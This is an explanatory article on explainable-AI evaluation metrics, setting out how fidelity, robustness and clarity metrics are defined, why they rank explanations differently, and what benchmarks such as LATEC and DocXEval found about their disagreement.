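# When explanation metrics disagree: choosing which property to put first for a given use

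## What do explanation metrics measure?

People now use machine-learning models to help make decisions in medicine, finance and public policy, but many of these models are too complex for anyone to see why an input led to a particular output. The field of explainable AI develops methods for explaining such outputs. Most of these methods take a finished model and one of its outputs and produce an account of what in the input mattered. An explanation metric is a formula that scores such an account, so that a developer or an auditor can compare one explanation with another. Researchers have proposed many such metrics, and they often rank the same explanations differently.

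### Explaining a refused loan

Suppose a bank's model gives a loan application a refusal score of 0.80, and the bank turns the applicant down. The application has four features: missed payments, existing debt, income, and years at the current address. A *feature attribution* gives each feature a number for its contribution to that one output, such as 0.30 for missed payments, 0.20 for debt, 0.10 for income and 0 for the address. A *rationale* names a subset of the features as the reasons, in this case missed payments and debt, without giving them numbers. Keeping only the few features with the highest values turns an attribution into a rationale.

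Methods compute attributions in different ways, so they can give different results. LIME runs the model on altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what a feature adds to every possible subset of the other features. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use such tools at work. Of these, 21 had often seen explanations of the same prediction disagree on the top features, their order or their sign. One recalled a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In 86% of the responses to a separate online study of 24 data scientists, participants either used an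 arbitrary rule to settle such disagreements, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

### Why there is no answer key

Researchers usually can't judge an explanation by comparing it with the correct one. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of explanation metrics: finding the correct explanation would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, and people use explanation methods because they lack that knowledge. Researchers can train a toy model to rely on a cue they have planted, then check whether an explanation identifies it, but a bank has no such cue in its credit model.

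Human judgement is a poor measure of whether an explanation reflects what the model relied on. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. It calls a rationale plausible if people agree with it and faithful if the model relied on it. On the movie reviews, attention weights (numbers inside the network that govern how much each word feeds into the next step) matched the human markings better than LIME did, with overlap scores of 0.417 and 0.280. Yet removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.187, compared with 0.129 for the words that attention ranked highest. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a person who finds an explanation strange also cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is wrong.

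Researchers judge explanations by *properties*, the qualities they want a good explanation to have. Three recur throughout the literature. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately the explanation represents the model's behaviour. Robustness, or stability, is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Clarity is how easily a person can understand the explanation.

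A property is described in ordinary language, and someone has to turn it into a formula, called a *metric*, before it can be computed. One property can have dozens of metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use metrics, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups of similar function. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, note that what one paper calls robustness another calls stability or even fidelity. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that requiring an explanation to describe the model accurately does not settle what the explanation claims, which altered inputs are relevant to that claim, or how to summarize the results. A good score on one fidelity metric therefore shows that an explanation has passed one test of fidelity, which is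 not enough to call it faithful without qualification.

### Fidelity

Most fidelity metrics alter the input and watch the model's score. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed *infidelity*, which treats an attribution as a set of predictions:

infidelity = average over I of ( φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

Here s(x) is the model's score for the input x, φ is the list of attributions, and I is an alteration, subtracted from the input. The product φ·I is the fall in the score that the attributions predict, and the expression in square brackets is the actual fall. A lower value of the metric is better, and zero is perfect. In the loan case, each feature counts as 1 when it has the applicant's value and 0 when a neutral value replaces it. The attributions predict that replacing both missed payments and debt with neutral values will lower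 the score by 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. If the score drops from 0.80 to 0.40, the prediction is off by 0.10, and this alteration contributes its squared error, 0.01, to the average.

The evaluator chooses which alterations to average over, and this choice can change which explanation is optimal. Yeh and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is optimal when the alterations are very small changes to one feature at a time, while the Shapley values are optimal under a certain distribution over subsets of features.

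*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) defines a metric closely related to infidelity. The metric is the correlation, across random subsets of the features, between the sum of a subset's attributions and the fall in the output when that subset is replaced. A higher correlation is better. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every attribution changes the infidelity but not this score.

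For rationales, DeYoung and colleagues use a pair of metrics:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

The rationale, R, is the set of named features. *Comprehensiveness* is how much the score falls when these features are removed. Higher is better, because a model that relied on them should become less confident without them. *Sufficiency* is how much the score falls when only these features are kept. Despite the name, lower is better, because a small fall means the rationale was nearly enough to produce the output by itself. With missed payments and debt as the rationale, comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. If the score is 0.65 when only those two features keep their values, sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15.

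An evaluator can delete words from a text, as DeYoung and colleagues do, but a loan application must include an income, so the evaluator has to replace it with another value, called the *baseline*. Bhatt and colleagues list several candidates: an input for which the model's output is near zero, the mean of the training data, or a value that a generative model supplies. Replacing the applicant's income with the average income is a different experiment from replacing it with zero, and the two can give the same explanation different scores.

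### Robustness

The case for robustness is that people carry an explanation over to similar inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, show how badly this can go. An image classifier gave a photograph a probability of 0.7308 of showing a bull mastiff, and gave a barely distinguishable altered copy 0.7307. The two maps of which pixels had mattered were remarkably different. Two common metrics quantify the effect:

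max-sensitivity = the largest ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all inputs y within distance r of x

local Lipschitz estimate = the largest ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖ over the same inputs

The double bars stand for distance. Max-sensitivity, from Yeh and colleagues, is the greatest change in the explanation within the neighbourhood. The Lipschitz estimate, from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input. Lower is better for both. A second applicant might differ from the first only by 0.1 on a rescaled income and get the same refusal score, but receive an attribution in which the values for missed payments and income are swapped (0.10 and 0.30 instead of 0.30 and 0.10). The distance between the two attributions is about 0.28, so max-sensitivity is at least 0.28 for any radius that includes the second applicant, and the Lipschitz estimate is at least 2.8.

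Subhash and colleagues observe that limiting max-sensitivity still allows an explanation to jump abruptly inside the neighbourhood, whereas limiting the ratio forces explanations to converge as the inputs do. A practical drawback of the ratio, which Yeh and colleagues point out, is that it can be unbounded for gradient explanations of common networks. Neither metric has a natural threshold for an acceptable score. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use theirs only to compare methods, and even these comparisons need care, because a method will look twice as sensitive if all its attributions are twice as large.

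A useless explanation can also get a perfect robustness score. An explanation that gives every applicant the same four numbers never changes, so its max-sensitivity is zero, the best possible value. Yeh and colleagues conclude that sensitivity only partly measures what people want from an explanation.

### Clarity

Clarity metrics start from the idea that people can take in only so much at once. Bhatt and colleagues turn the attributions into shares of the total and compute their entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread:

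complexity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σ|φⱼ|

A lower value means a simpler explanation. The value is 0 if one feature has all the weight and ln d if all d features have equal weight. In the loan example, the shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0 give about 1.01, against a maximum of ln 4, or 1.39. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so two features with attributions of −0.5 and 0.5 count as an even split, even though they push in opposite directions.

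*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) instead measures sparseness, using the Gini index that economists use for income inequality. The index runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better here because it means that fewer features carry most of the attribution's weight. The paper's motivating example is also a loan decision, which customers, data scientists and regulators all want explained in simple terms.

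Both formulas measure an explanation's size, which is only a proxy for how easy a reader finds it. Subhash and colleagues define this property as the cognitive effort an explanation requires, but concede that the computational definitions all measure some form of size. An attribution that puts all its weight on one obscurely coded variable has an entropy of zero, yet the applicant may learn nothing from it.

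### Proxies and people

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by how close they come to real use. *Application-grounded* evaluation tests whether explanations help domain experts do the real task better, such as doctors making diagnoses. *Human-grounded* evaluation gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation, or choosing the better of two explanations. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and relies on a formal proxy for explanation quality. It is the cheapest level, and every formula above belongs to it.

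Doshi-Velez and Kim say that proxies are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. A researcher who reports that a method is sparser than its rivals is therefore assuming that someone has shown that sparseness helps. This condition matters most for clarity, which by definition depends on a reader. Fidelity and robustness are relations between an explanation, a model and its inputs, so one can at least define them without mentioning a reader.

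Finding out whether a good fidelity score makes an explanation useful requires a test with people, and Yeh and colleagues ran a small one. They trained two classifiers on captioned pictures of birds and frogs, one of which relied on the picture and the other on the caption. Sixteen people saw explanations and had to say whether the model had used the picture or the caption. They were right 88% of the time with the explanation built to minimise infidelity, and 47 to 53% of the time, about chance, with three standard gradient-based explanations, whose infidelity was much higher. The result is encouraging for infidelity, but the best-performing explanation had an advantage because the metric was defined by removing either the picture or the caption, the same distinction the participants had to draw.

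### Two kinds of conflict

Two metrics conflict when they rank the same two explanations in different orders. This can happen between metrics of the same property or metrics of different properties. The data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' study described a different kind of disagreement, in which two explanations of one output differ. Two very different explanations can have the same order on every metric, while the order of two explanations that name the same top features can change from one metric to the next.

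One kind of conflict lies within a single property. Let the loan applicant have a choice of two rationales:

| Rationale | Score without these features | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with only these features | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and debt | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Missed payments and income | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

Both metrics are meant to measure fidelity, but the first rationale is more faithful by comprehensiveness and the second by sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics *rank-non-equivalent* when such a reversal is possible for some model, input and pair of explanations, and they prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are all rank-non-equivalent to one another. Their proof does not show how often reversals happen, but they do occur in real data. On the movie reviews of DeYoung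 and colleagues, gradient explanations score better than attention weights on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129) but worse on sufficiency (0.112 against 0.097, where lower is better). These gaps are small and no significance test is reported, but the same reversal appears in five of the seven datasets. In all seven, however, the two metrics agree on which of the three methods compared is best.

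The other kind of conflict is between properties. Yeh and colleagues scored seven methods on photographs from ImageNet. The method designed to minimise infidelity when square patches are removed from the image had by far the best infidelity (0.04, against 0.15 to 0.25 for the others) but the worst max-sensitivity (1.33, against 0.41 for the best method). On images of handwritten digits, the same method scored best on both, so the conflict depends on the data as well as the method.

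These two kinds of disagreement call for different responses. When two fidelity metrics disagree, one of them may be a bad measure of fidelity, or "fidelity" may refer to more than one property worth measuring. A fidelity metric and a robustness metric can disagree even if both are flawless, because improving an explanation on one property may make it worse on the other.

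## How often do metrics disagree about which method is best?

Papers that report reversals between metrics usually score only a few methods with a few metrics. To find out how common reversals are, researchers have scored many methods with many metrics on the same models. They measure agreement mainly by rank correlation and by the spread of ranks. A rank correlation compares the orders that two metrics produce, and is 1 if the orders are identical, near 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The spread of ranks measures how much a single method's rank varies across metrics, and is large if, for example, one metric ranks the method 2nd and another ranks it 15th.

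### The LATEC benchmark

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, built a benchmark called LATEC from 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics. Eleven of the metrics measure fidelity, six measure robustness, and three measure complexity, the usual proxy for clarity. The explanations are all heat maps that show which parts of an input mattered. The inputs are flat images, three-dimensional medical scans, and point clouds, which represent a solid object as a set of points in space. For each kind of input, the researchers used three datasets and three neural networks. The benchmark covers 7,560 combinations of method, metric, dataset and network. There would be 9,180, but some methods don't work with every kind of network or input.

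The raw scores have no common scale, so Klein and colleagues compared ranks. They first asked whether the metrics agree more than they would by chance. For each method, they collected its ranks from all the metrics for one property. If eleven fidelity metrics measured the same thing, they would give a method similar ranks, perhaps between 3rd and 6th. Ranks drawn at random from 1 to 17 would have a standard deviation of about 4.9. They used Levene's test, a standard way to compare variances, to check whether the observed spread was significantly smaller than the random one.

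On images, the metrics passed this test in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, DeepLIFT SHAP and expected gradients, which all approximate Shapley values. They passed in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, Input×Gradient, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM. Occlusion covers part of the image and records how far the score falls. Input×Gradient and DeepLIFT work backwards from the output through the network, and Score-CAM builds its map from the network's internal activations.

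Klein and colleagues set the significance level at 0.1, so random ranks would pass the test about 10% of the time. The observed 27% is somewhat better than that. Ranks that failed the test weren't necessarily random, because a test on only three, six or eleven ranks will often miss moderate agreement. However, the 27% is an average over all three properties, and the complexity metrics hardly ever disagreed, so the share for fidelity and robustness alone was probably lower.

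The spread between metrics was about the same for every dataset and network, so switching to another standard test set doesn't avoid the problem. The spread varied much more between explanation methods. Agreement can also mean that a method is consistently bad. Kernel SHAP, one of the three methods with high agreement, never ranks better than 8th on any fidelity metric for images.

### Conflicts in the image rankings

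The ranks of four methods on images, out of 17 with 1 as the best, show how much depends on the metric:

| Method | Best rank on a fidelity metric | Worst rank on a fidelity metric | Mean rank, robustness | Mean rank, complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 1 | 11 | 4.2 | 17.0 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 1 | 16 | 11.2 | 1.0 |
| LRP attention | 1 | 17 | 8.2 | 12.3 |
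| Kernel SHAP | 8 | 17 | 14.5 | 14.3 |

Expected gradients averages the model's gradients over many reference inputs, so the user doesn't have to choose a single baseline. It has the best mean robustness rank of all 17 methods. It also comes first on the insertion metric, which starts from a blank or blurred image, restores pixels in order of attribution, and measures how fast the model's score recovers. Klein and colleagues recommend it as an initial choice in many situations. But its rankings conflict between properties, because it comes last on all three complexity metrics. A developer who put clarity first and trusted those metrics would reject it.

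LRP's rankings conflict even within a single property, fidelity. LRP passes the output back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs. It ranks first on sufficiency but between 11th and 16th, in the bottom half, on the other ten fidelity metrics. LATEC's sufficiency metric, unlike the one in the loan example, scores whether inputs with similar explanations receive the same prediction. A paper that reported only sufficiency could present LRP as the most faithful method.

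The disagreement is even wider for LRP attention, which combines relevance propagation with the attention weights of a transformer network. It ranks first on three fidelity metrics and 16th or 17th on three others. Its fidelity ranks have a standard deviation of about 6.0, more than random ranks would have. Klein and colleagues found such splits for all three attention-based methods they tested, and they consider the risk of a biased choice of metric by far the highest for this group. At least six different methods rank first on at least one of the eleven fidelity metrics.

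Robustness metrics also disagree with each other. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from one baseline to the input, ranks first on max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate but between 11th and 13th on the other four robustness metrics.

The rankings also depend on the kind of input. LIME has the worst average fidelity rank on images but the best on point clouds, which have far fewer dimensions. Within one kind of input, the rankings mostly stayed the same across datasets and networks. A developer who works with images can therefore learn something from someone else's image benchmark, but much less from one on another kind of data.

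These results help explain why the earlier literature is hard to use. Klein and colleagues reviewed 18 previous studies of explanation methods for images and found that the studies contradicted each other on some methods. Grad-CAM, a popular method that makes coarse heat maps from a late layer of the network, did well in some studies and badly in others. None of the 18 had tested expected gradients.

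### When the metrics agree and may still be wrong

The three complexity metrics produced nearly identical rankings, but Klein and colleagues do not find this agreement reassuring. The metrics rank Grad-CAM, its relatives and the attention methods as more complex than most, although their maps look more localised and less noisy than the others. The researchers attribute this to the formulas, which treat every pixel separately and ignore whether the highlighted pixels are next to each other.

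Suppose one explanation highlights a solid patch of 5,000 pixels over a dog's head, and another highlights 500 isolated pixels scattered across the picture. If each explanation weights its highlighted pixels equally, the entropy formula gives the first a complexity of ln 5,000, or about 8.5, and the second ln 500, or about 6.2. The second gets the better score, but most people would find the first easier to understand.

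Researchers first demonstrated these metrics on very small images, such as handwritten digits, where a single pixel matters more. Klein and colleagues suspect that the metrics stop working at higher resolutions. They base this on their own comparison of the maps with the scores and did not confirm it with a user study. They recommend either new metrics or careful user studies, and they advise caution in reading the complexity results. That caution applies both to expected gradients' last place and to the first place of LRP, which tends to put its weight on very few pixels.

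### Ranking by each metric and reporting the spread

Researchers often normalise the scores from a few metrics and average them into one number. Klein and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on which metrics are included. One metric with extreme values can dominate the average, and the average hides whether the metrics agreed.

Their alternative is to rank the methods by each metric separately before combining the results. For each metric, they take the median of a method's standardised scores on each combination of dataset and network, average these medians, and rank the methods by that average. They then report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks together. A good mean rank with a small standard deviation indicates that most metrics support the result. If the standard deviation is large, the reader should look at the individual metrics before relying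 on the mean.

This scheme shows where metrics disagree, but its results still depend on which metrics are included. Three of the six robustness metrics in LATEC are variants of relative stability, and they give almost the same ranks on images. Expected gradients ranks first on all three, so its mean robustness rank of 4.2 counts one strength three times. Counting the three variants as one metric would worsen its mean rank to about 5.8, which would still be the best of the 17 methods, but by a smaller margin.

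### Which metrics are redundant

Whether two metrics duplicate each other is the main question of Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*. They applied 14 metrics to nine explanation methods and three dummy methods, such as a random heat map. They used 2,000 photographs from ImageNet with two networks, and 2,000 smaller images from a dataset called CIFAR-10 with one network. They compared the metrics by Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on pairs:

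τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

This form of τ applies to rankings without ties. Twelve methods make 66 pairs, and a τ of 0.9 means two metrics put 95% of those pairs in the same order. Stassin and colleagues treat two metrics with a τ above 0.9 as potentially redundant.

Two pairs of metrics ranked the methods very similarly. Sparseness, which uses the Gini index, and complexity, which uses entropy, had a τ between 0.94 and 1.0 in all three settings. Max-sensitivity, which takes the largest change in the explanation, and average sensitivity, which takes the mean change, had a τ of 0.91 and 1.0 on ImageNet and 0.88 on CIFAR-10. Reporting both metrics in either pair adds little, and readers may mistake two good scores for independent confirmation.

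By contrast, no pair of fidelity metrics was significantly correlated in all three settings. The closest pair, two metrics that correlate the attributions with the fall in the model's score, had correlations of 0.82 and 0.73 on ImageNet but no significant correlation on CIFAR-10. The correlations also changed with the baseline, the values that replace removed pixels. Pixel flipping, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first, and a monotonicity metric had a τ of −0.67 with a white baseline and −0.01 with random values from the image's own range.

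This result shows that a researcher can't assume one fidelity metric will substitute for another. It doesn't show that fidelity metrics are unrelated, because with only twelve methods a moderate correlation can easily miss significance. Metrics from different families, such as fidelity and robustness, were not significantly correlated on both ImageNet networks either, as one would expect if they measure different properties.

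### Tables and documents

Most of this evidence comes from images, but a credit model uses a table of named features. Barr and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared fidelity metrics for explanations of individual predictions on tabular data. They found that these metrics also disagreed, and concluded that users have no clear way to choose the most faithful explanation.

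In a larger tabular study, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation (replacing one feature at a time) to 32 datasets with between 4 and 1,776 features. They scored the explanations on two fidelity metrics, two robustness metrics and one complexity metric, and separated the cases that all their models predicted correctly from those that all of them predicted wrongly. Better model performance did not always come with better explanation scores. Dataset complexity and feature distribution seemed to affect the scores more.

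This finding is compatible with the stable rankings that Klein and colleagues report within one kind of input, because a difficult dataset could lower every method's score without changing the ranking. But the finding does mean that a fidelity score on one dataset is a poor guide to the score on another. The study can add only limited evidence on robustness, because its two robustness metrics, average sensitivity and max-sensitivity, are the pair that Stassin and colleagues found nearly redundant on images.

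Metrics agreed more in *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on scanned documents such as forms, receipts and letters. It scored 13 methods with 17 metrics on eight datasets and four models, which read a document's words and in some cases also use its layout and appearance. The researchers computed Spearman rank correlations between the metrics' rankings. Five fidelity metrics correlated strongly with one another, including the area over the perturbation curve, which measures how far the model's score falls as features are removed in order of attribution. A sixth, sensitivity-n, correlated moderately with those five, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Two more, infidelity and monotonicity, showed no correlation with any other fidelity metric.

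The design may explain part of the agreement. Saifullah and colleagues grouped the features into words and image patches, and used the same groups and replacement values for all five metrics. Stassin and colleagues also used one baseline at a time, but some of their metrics removed single pixels and others removed whole patches. The DocXEval correlations were also pooled across all datasets and models, whereas Stassin and colleagues required a pair to be significant in every setting.

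On documents, three complexity metrics, including sparseness and entropy, correlated at only 0.54 to 0.66, far below the near-perfect values on photographs. The choice of coefficient probably doesn't explain the gap, because Spearman's is usually higher than Kendall's on the same data. More likely, many of the methods were practically tied, so small random differences could rearrange their ranks. Saifullah and colleagues tested the differences for significance and found that the vast majority of methods were statistically indistinguishable on sparseness.

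A count of reversals can include near-ties, where two methods differ by a negligible amount on both metrics and a developer could use either. Ranks discard the size of the gap, so a study that counts reversals without testing the differences will overstate the disagreement that matters in practice.

The best method also differs between benchmarks. Occlusion is the most faithful method overall in DocXEval, but on images in LATEC it ranks anywhere from 2nd to 16th depending on the fidelity metric. Occlusion may have had an advantage in DocXEval because it replaced features with the same values as the fidelity metrics did, so it computed its attributions by nearly the same operation that the metrics used to test them.

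### Why a count of disagreements can't pick the right metric

Saifullah and colleagues call infidelity and monotonicity unsuitable for their setting, partly because of the lack of correlation and partly because neither metric could distinguish most of the methods from one another. Monotonicity can only be 0 or 1, and it was 0 most of the time because any small irregularity in the model's response is enough to fail it. Infidelity gave nearly identical scores to all methods except the two based on attention.

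Without such evidence, a metric's disagreement with the others would be weak evidence that it is wrong. Five metrics that agree may share a flaw, and the sixth may be the only one that measures fidelity properly. The five correlated metrics in DocXEval all replaced features with baseline values, while infidelity added noise to the input, so they tested the explanation in different ways. Similarly, the complexity metrics in LATEC agreed because they all ignored where pixels lie. Agreement among most metrics therefore can't replace checking each one against a case where the right answer is known.

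### Two models under one explanation method

Developers also use explanation metrics to compare models. Some researchers, for example, train models to produce better heat maps and need a score to show that the training worked. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) compared two networks trained to sort brain scans into three types of tumour, using 3,064 scans from 233 patients. They trained one network in the ordinary way and the other with an extra term that rewards consistent heat maps, so that flipping or cropping a scan changes its heat map in the same way. They explained both networks with Grad-CAM.

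The heat maps of the second network matched the tumours better. The hottest pixel fell inside the tumour in 36.02% of cases, compared with 27.24% for the ordinary network. Whether the maps were also more faithful depended on the metric:

| Fidelity metric | Ordinary training | Consistency training | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 | Consistency training |
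| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 | Ordinary training |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 | Neither |

Deletion, the counterpart of insertion, removes the highest-ranked pixels first and tracks the fall in the model's score. IROF removes whole regions instead of single pixels. Even on insertion alone, the order changed with tumor type. Ordinary training scored better for meningiomas (0.96 against 0.90), and consistency training scored better for gliomas (0.92 against 0.81).

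The overall insertion and deletion scores each differ by only 0.05 between networks, less than their standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.07 across the five splits of the patients. Akter and colleagues trained each network with a single random seed and draw no statistical conclusion from such small differences. Their results are best read as a failure to find a consistent gain in fidelity, and do not establish that the best network really depends on the metric.

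The better match with the tumours doesn't settle the question either. Earlier work found that a model can predict the tumour type in this dataset from parts of the scan outside the tumour, so a faithful heat map may match the tumour poorly.

### Written explanations from language models

When a language model explains its answer in ordinary sentences, the explanation has no attributions to rank. Fidelity metrics for such explanations usually measure whether the model's answer changes after an edit to the explanation or the question. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these metrics on step-by-step justifications that GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama, and Mistral-7B each wrote for an answer.

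One metric averages three scores, which measure whether the explanation can be used to answer questions the model generates from it, whether the model changes its answer when the explanation is rewritten to support another, and whether the model detects that information is missing after the keywords it chose are removed. The other uses a single test, in which the model edits its explanation as little as possible to support a different answer, then answers the question again in a separate session with the edited text as context. If it switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful.

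On ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require common sense, the two metrics gave conflicting labels to 48.3% of the explanations. The rate ranged from 35.8% for Mistral-7B to 54.2% for the larger Llama. Across all six datasets in the study, it was 50.4%. If the two metrics' labels were unrelated and one metric labelled half of the explanations faithful, they would conflict 50% of the time. The result is more surprising because one of the three parts of the first metric is very similar to the second metric.

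However, the exact rate of conflict depends on a cut-off. The first metric gives a score between 0 and 1, and Dhaini and colleagues labelled an explanation faithful if its score reached the 75th percentile for that model and dataset. That should label about a quarter of the explanations faithful, but on a set of maths problems it labelled at least 158 of the 250 from Mistral-7B faithful, presumably because many had the same score. The 48.3% is also not comparable with the rank correlations for heat maps, because it is based on labels for single explanations.

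The choice of metric still had practical effects. Dhaini and colleagues used each metric to select the most faithful explanations, then put these into prompts as worked examples. On the maths problems, examples selected by the first metric raised average accuracy by 7.3 percentage points over randomly selected ones, while those selected by the second left it almost unchanged. The effect varied widely between models. For Mistral-7B, accuracy fell by 5.7 points with the first metric's examples and by 40.5 points with the second's.

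## Why do two metrics of the same property give opposite rankings?

A hypothetical model's score depends on three features, A, B and C. The score starts at 0.1. It rises by 0.6 if A or B is present, with no further rise if both are, and by 0.2 if C is present. An input with all three features therefore gets 0.9. One explanation attributes this score to A and another to C.

| Feature named | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with only it | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
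|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

C is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, and A is better by sufficiency. Both calculations are correct and involve no noise or estimation. The rankings reverse because A and B are redundant. Removing A has no effect because B still supplies the 0.6, but A also supplies the 0.6 when it is the only feature kept.

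The two metrics could not give opposite rankings if each feature added a fixed amount to the score regardless of the others. A rationale's comprehensiveness would then be the sum of the amounts for the features it names, and its sufficiency would be the sum for the features it leaves out. Because the two would always add up to the same total, a rationale that did better on one would also do better on the other. This no longer holds when features are redundant, or when they interact in the opposite way and are needed together. If the 0.6 required both A and B, A would do better on comprehensiveness (0.6 against 0.2 for C), while C would do better on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.6 against 0.8 for A).

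Explanations outside machine learning raise the same problem. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, describes a species of beetle whose wings grow longer than normal at certain temperatures if the beetle has either of two mutations. The temperature is necessary, but neither mutation is, because the other would have the same effect. The philosopher Peter Lipton argues that people prefer necessary causes, which favours the temperature as the explanation. James Woodward argues that people also value sufficiency, and prefer a cause that produces the effect on its own.

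### Requiring both

DeYoung and colleagues treat comprehensiveness and sufficiency as answers to separate questions and favor neither metric. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) also separates the questions. It tests whether a feature is necessary by changing only that feature and checking whether the output can change, and whether it is sufficient by fixing that feature and letting all the others vary.

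Another response, found in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), is that a faithful rationale should do well on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In the A, B, C example, the only rationale with the best possible score on both metrics names all three features. Naming every feature achieves this for any model whose score never falls as features are added, so the requirement is only useful with a limit on length. But the conflict returns under such a limit. If the limit is two features, A and B together have the better comprehensiveness (0.6 against 0.2), while A and C together have the better sufficiency (0 against 0.2, where lower is better).

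*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) combines the two requirements in a weighted average:

combined error = α × sufficiency gap + (1 − α) × necessity gap

The sufficiency gap is the distance between the original score and the score with only the named features. The necessity gap is the distance between the score without the named features and the score with no features at all. Lower is better for both. Naming A gives gaps of 0.2 and 0.8, and naming C gives 0.6 and 0.6, so A ranks higher if α, the weight on the sufficiency gap, is above 1/3, and C does if it is below. The paper proves that a low combined error limits both gaps for any α strictly between 0 and 1. But the proof does not determine α, so the evaluator still has to decide how much each requirement matters.

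### The three parts of a fidelity test

Shanklin and colleagues give a general account of these reversals. In their terms, a single reversal is enough to make two metrics rank-non-equivalent, so the A, B, C example already proves this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their own proof also covers infidelity. It uses one input with four features, a model score of 20 for that input, and three attributions:

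| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is best on a different metric. Infidelity here removes one feature at a time, and the values 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly match the resulting falls in the score. The other two metrics keep or remove the two features with the highest values. Keeping only the first two features gives a score of just 1, so the attribution with zero infidelity has the worst sufficiency. The reversals don't depend on odd model behavior, since adding a feature never lowers this model's score.

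To show where such metrics differ, Shanklin and colleagues write each one in a common form:

fidelity of an explanation = 𝒜 [ ℓ( s(x), s(x′) ) ], over comparisons x′ from ν

The comparisons, ν, are the altered inputs x′ that the evaluator compares with the original input x. The assessment rule, ℓ, determines how strongly the model's response to each altered input supports the explanation. The aggregation, 𝒜, combines these assessments into a single number, usually their mean. These three parts make up a *specification* of fidelity.

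The evaluator may not query the model to choose the comparisons, and the assessment rule may use the model only through its scores for x and x′. Shanklin and colleagues also require the rewritten metric to rank every pair of explanations as the original does. They rewrite eight metrics in this way. One of them, the prediction gap on important features (PGI), adds random noise to the features that an attribution ranks highest and measures how far the score moves. It and the three metrics from the proof break down as follows:

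| Metric | Comparisons | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs with alterations from a chosen distribution | A small squared error in the predicted change in score | Mean |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | A large fall in score | Mean of one comparison |
| PGI | Inputs with noise in the top-ranked features, for several numbers of features | A large change in score in either direction | Mean |
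| Sufficiency | The input with only the rationale | Little or no fall in score | Mean of one comparison |

Shanklin and colleagues sort the metrics into three families by the claim each one tests. Infidelity tests *correspondence*, meaning that the attribution values should predict or track changes in the score. Comprehensiveness and PGI test *dependence*, meaning that disturbing the named features should move the score. Sufficiency belongs to the *retained support and invariance* family, where the named features should be enough to keep the score high, or disturbing the remaining features should leave it unchanged.

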